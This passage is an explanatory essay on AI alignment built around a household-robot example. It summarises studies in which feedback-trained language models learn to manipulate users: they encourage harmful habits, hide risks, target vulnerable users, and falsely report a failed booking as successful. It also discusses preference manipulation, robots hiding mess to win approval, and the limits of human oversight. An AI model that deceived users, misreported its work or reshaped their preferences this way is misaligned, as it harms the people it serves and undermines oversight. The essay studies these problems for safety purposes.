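Hiding the frozen pizzas for a month might also change what Ana wants to eat. The assistance game rules this out by assumption, because $\theta$ stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption. In their model, the robot's action affects both the next state and the person's next preferences:

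$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The robot's total reward is still a sum of terms $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, but the designer now has to say which $\theta$ each term uses.

In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction may have helped cause this change, because soothing her health worries raised her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied, though the earlier Alice might be horrified.

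Judging each moment by the preferences she has at that moment can reward this kind of influence. In another example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it changes his preferences so that each later one scores +100. The total is +100 after three theories, and each further one adds another 100.

Judging everything by his first preferences doesn't solve the problem either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences count:

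| Preferences that count | Attraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | She is the one living through it | The robot gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is acceptable if she approves in the end |
| Those she started with | The robot gains nothing directly by changing her mind | Old preferences are locked in, and she may end up unhappy |
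| Those she would have developed without the robot | She can still change naturally | The robot can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her |
| Those she has at each moment, if the robot leaves their development unchanged | No influence on what she wants | The robot may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | The robot can't plan to profit from a later change | Quick tricks still pay, and the robot is less capable |
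| One set that the designer considers correct | It works if the designer is right | Somebody has to choose, and the robot may still push her away from that set |
| All those she could come to have | The robot acts only if every version of her is at least as well off as without it | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Planning fewer steps ahead would stop the assistant from converting Bob, because the benefit of converting him takes three steps to appear. But a recommendation program that plans only one step ahead has an incentive to show clickbait, which gets a click now and makes the user trust it less later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon removes all the bad incentives.

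Three of the eight answers also compare having the robot with not having it, or use what Ana would have wanted without it. The paper acknowledges that this comparison can be hard to define. It is especially hard when the robot is a partner, because after a year of cooking together, nobody knows what Ana would like to eat if the robot had never arrived.

The table doesn't show that a robot should avoid all influence. When Nikolaidis's robot persuaded people to turn a table the better way, it changed their method but not what they wanted. For changes in what Ana wants, the last answer in the table seems the safest starting point. The robot could do what every version of her would welcome, such as keeping the fridge clean, without asking, and ask before doing anything that only a changed Ana would welcome. Someone would still have to decide what to do about Alice and the fast food.

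### Approval and the goal behind it

A robot can also improve its ratings without changing what Ana wants, by learning what makes her press the thumbs-up button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on this kind of approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, another language model supplied their thumbs up or down, and training made responses that got a thumbs up more likely.

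Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation:

- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, the model learned to encourage them.
- When users were undecided about doing something harmful, it left out the risks.
- On political questions, it agreed with even extreme views.
- When a flight booking failed, it told users that it had succeeded.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such responses, which isn't realistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first test with mixtures of users. Even when only 2 percent were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

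This makes the problem hard to detect. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and the difference vanished when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but had little effect on the behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

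The experiment used only simulated users, and it isn't clear how closely they resemble real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compares human and simulated users in conversations with language models, found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models and people were less so. The simulated users' sycophancy jumped at the first reply and kept rising. The study didn't test for manipulation, and it used different simulations, but its results are a reason not to treat the rates in Williams and colleagues' experiment as estimates for real people. The case for targeting is stronger, because targeting requires only a few users who reward the wrong thing. Williams and colleagues also cite a separate study in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real raters.

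The person who booked a flight wanted a seat on the plane, but the model was rewarded only for pleasing her with its message. The same problem could arise in a kitchen. If the robot is rewarded for Ana's approval at the end of the evening, it earns as much by hiding the dirty pans in the oven as by washing them, whereas a reward for a clean kitchen would give it nothing for hiding them.

A robot that pursues Ana's goal can still use her approval as evidence of whether it has achieved that goal. Suppose Ana would press thumbs up 90 percent of the time whether the pans had been cleaned or just put in the oven, because she doesn't look there. Her approval then doesn't change the odds that the pans are clean, so a robot that understands this will check the oven.

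Emmons and colleagues give a similar example. An assistant installs a program on a user's computer with the error log off, and the installation works half the time. When the user runs her experiment, the pair gains 1 point if the program works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 points on average, so she shouldn't. If the assistant turns the log on, she runs it only when the installation worked, and the pair gains 0.5 points on average. An assistant that shares her goal therefore reveals its failures, whereas earlier research that Emmons and colleagues cite found that RLHF can reward hiding error messages.

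Training on the goal is easiest in a simulation, where the program has access to the goal. AssistanceZero learned from the true plan of the house, although its designers warned that rewarding only the assistant's own blocks could teach it to get in the human's way. CollabLLM's reward combined task success with a rating of the conversation, so part of it was still a form of approval. At home, nobody can give the robot the true $\theta$, so it has to infer it, and that inference is only as good as its model of what Ana noticed. The robot may also still gain by changing her goal.

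### Does a busy partner catch mistakes?

All of this makes Ana's own judgement more important, but she is usually doing something else. In the off-switch game, she could mistakenly block a good action or allow a bad one. When she is busy at the sink, she is more likely to allow a bad one by saying "fine" without looking.

Suppose she does this with probability $u$ and otherwise judges the tub perfectly. Waiting is then worth

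$$(1-u) \times 6 + u \times 2 = 6 - 4u$$

This is never less than the 2 points for acting at once, so the robot still has no reason to bypass her. But at $u = 0.8$ it throws out food she wanted in 32 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent if it never asked. If each question also loses the robot a point, a robot with an accurate model of her will stop asking once $u$ exceeds 0.75, meaning she approves more than three quarters of requests without looking.

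Experiments on human-AI teams give some idea of how well people correct a machine in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' $g$, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

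A human-robot team can be less accurate than the robot alone. Say the robot is right 90 percent of the time about whether a glass is clean, Ana is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right in 72 percent of cases and disagree in 26 percent. If Ana settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair is right 85 percent of the time, which is better than Ana but worse than the robot. To do better than the robot, she has to pick the right answer in more than 69 percent of disagreements, so she needs some way of telling when the robot is wrong.

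Overreliance, which means accepting a machine's wrong answers, can't fully explain such losses, though people often blame it. If Ana accepted everything the robot said, the pair would be right 90 percent of the time, as often as the robot. A team that scores below its AI must also be rejecting some correct answers or losing accuracy in the way it works together.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review with newer studies, all on generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the results, which gave 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did clearly better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$). The pattern was the same as in the earlier review, although the AI systems were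 much more capable.

The newer studies differed from the earlier review on one finding. The review had found that people gained from AI when they were better than it was, which is when they have the best chance of catching its mistakes. In the newer studies, people showed no such advantage in that case, but gained a lot when the AI was better.

Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, and people gained more when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these are exploratory comparisons between studies, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

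These reviews measure how well the team performed, not how many of the machine's errors the person noticed, and most of the tasks they cover are very different from washing dishes, so they don't settle whether being busy makes Ana a worse judge. But they suggest that performance and oversight conflict. If Ana washes the pans while the robot washes the plates, they may get more done, but nobody is checking the plates.

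### A partner and an outside judge

Ana knows things about the robot that an outside judge would miss. She has seen wet glasses slip from its gripper, and she will find the pans in the oven when she next wants to bake. She can also stop the arm before the glass falls, while someone watching a recording can only give the robot a lower score afterwards.

But she isn't independent. Her own work affects the result, so she may blame the robot for a greasy plate that she forgot to scrape. The robot influences what she sees, and over a year it may influence what she wants. It also has a lot of information about her. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share, but it can learn what works on a particular user. A robot that has spent a year in Ana's kitchen has had far more chance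 to learn this than a chatbot has in one conversation.

An outside judge is harder for the robot to influence but sees less, and can be misled by a photograph of a clean worktop, so it makes sense to use both. Ana would correct the robot as they work, and someone who doesn't live with it would occasionally check a few evenings' work in detail, including the inside of the oven. The inspector could also compare what the robot does now with what Ana first asked for, and ask her about any difference.

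Inspections take time, so someone has to decide which evenings to inspect. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies the related problem of when to use limited human oversight, and treats it as separate from learning what the human wants. The robot's uncertainty would be a poor guide for choosing evenings, because Carey's faulty robot was sure of the action that did the damage. Someone other than the robot should choose at least some of the evenings at random.
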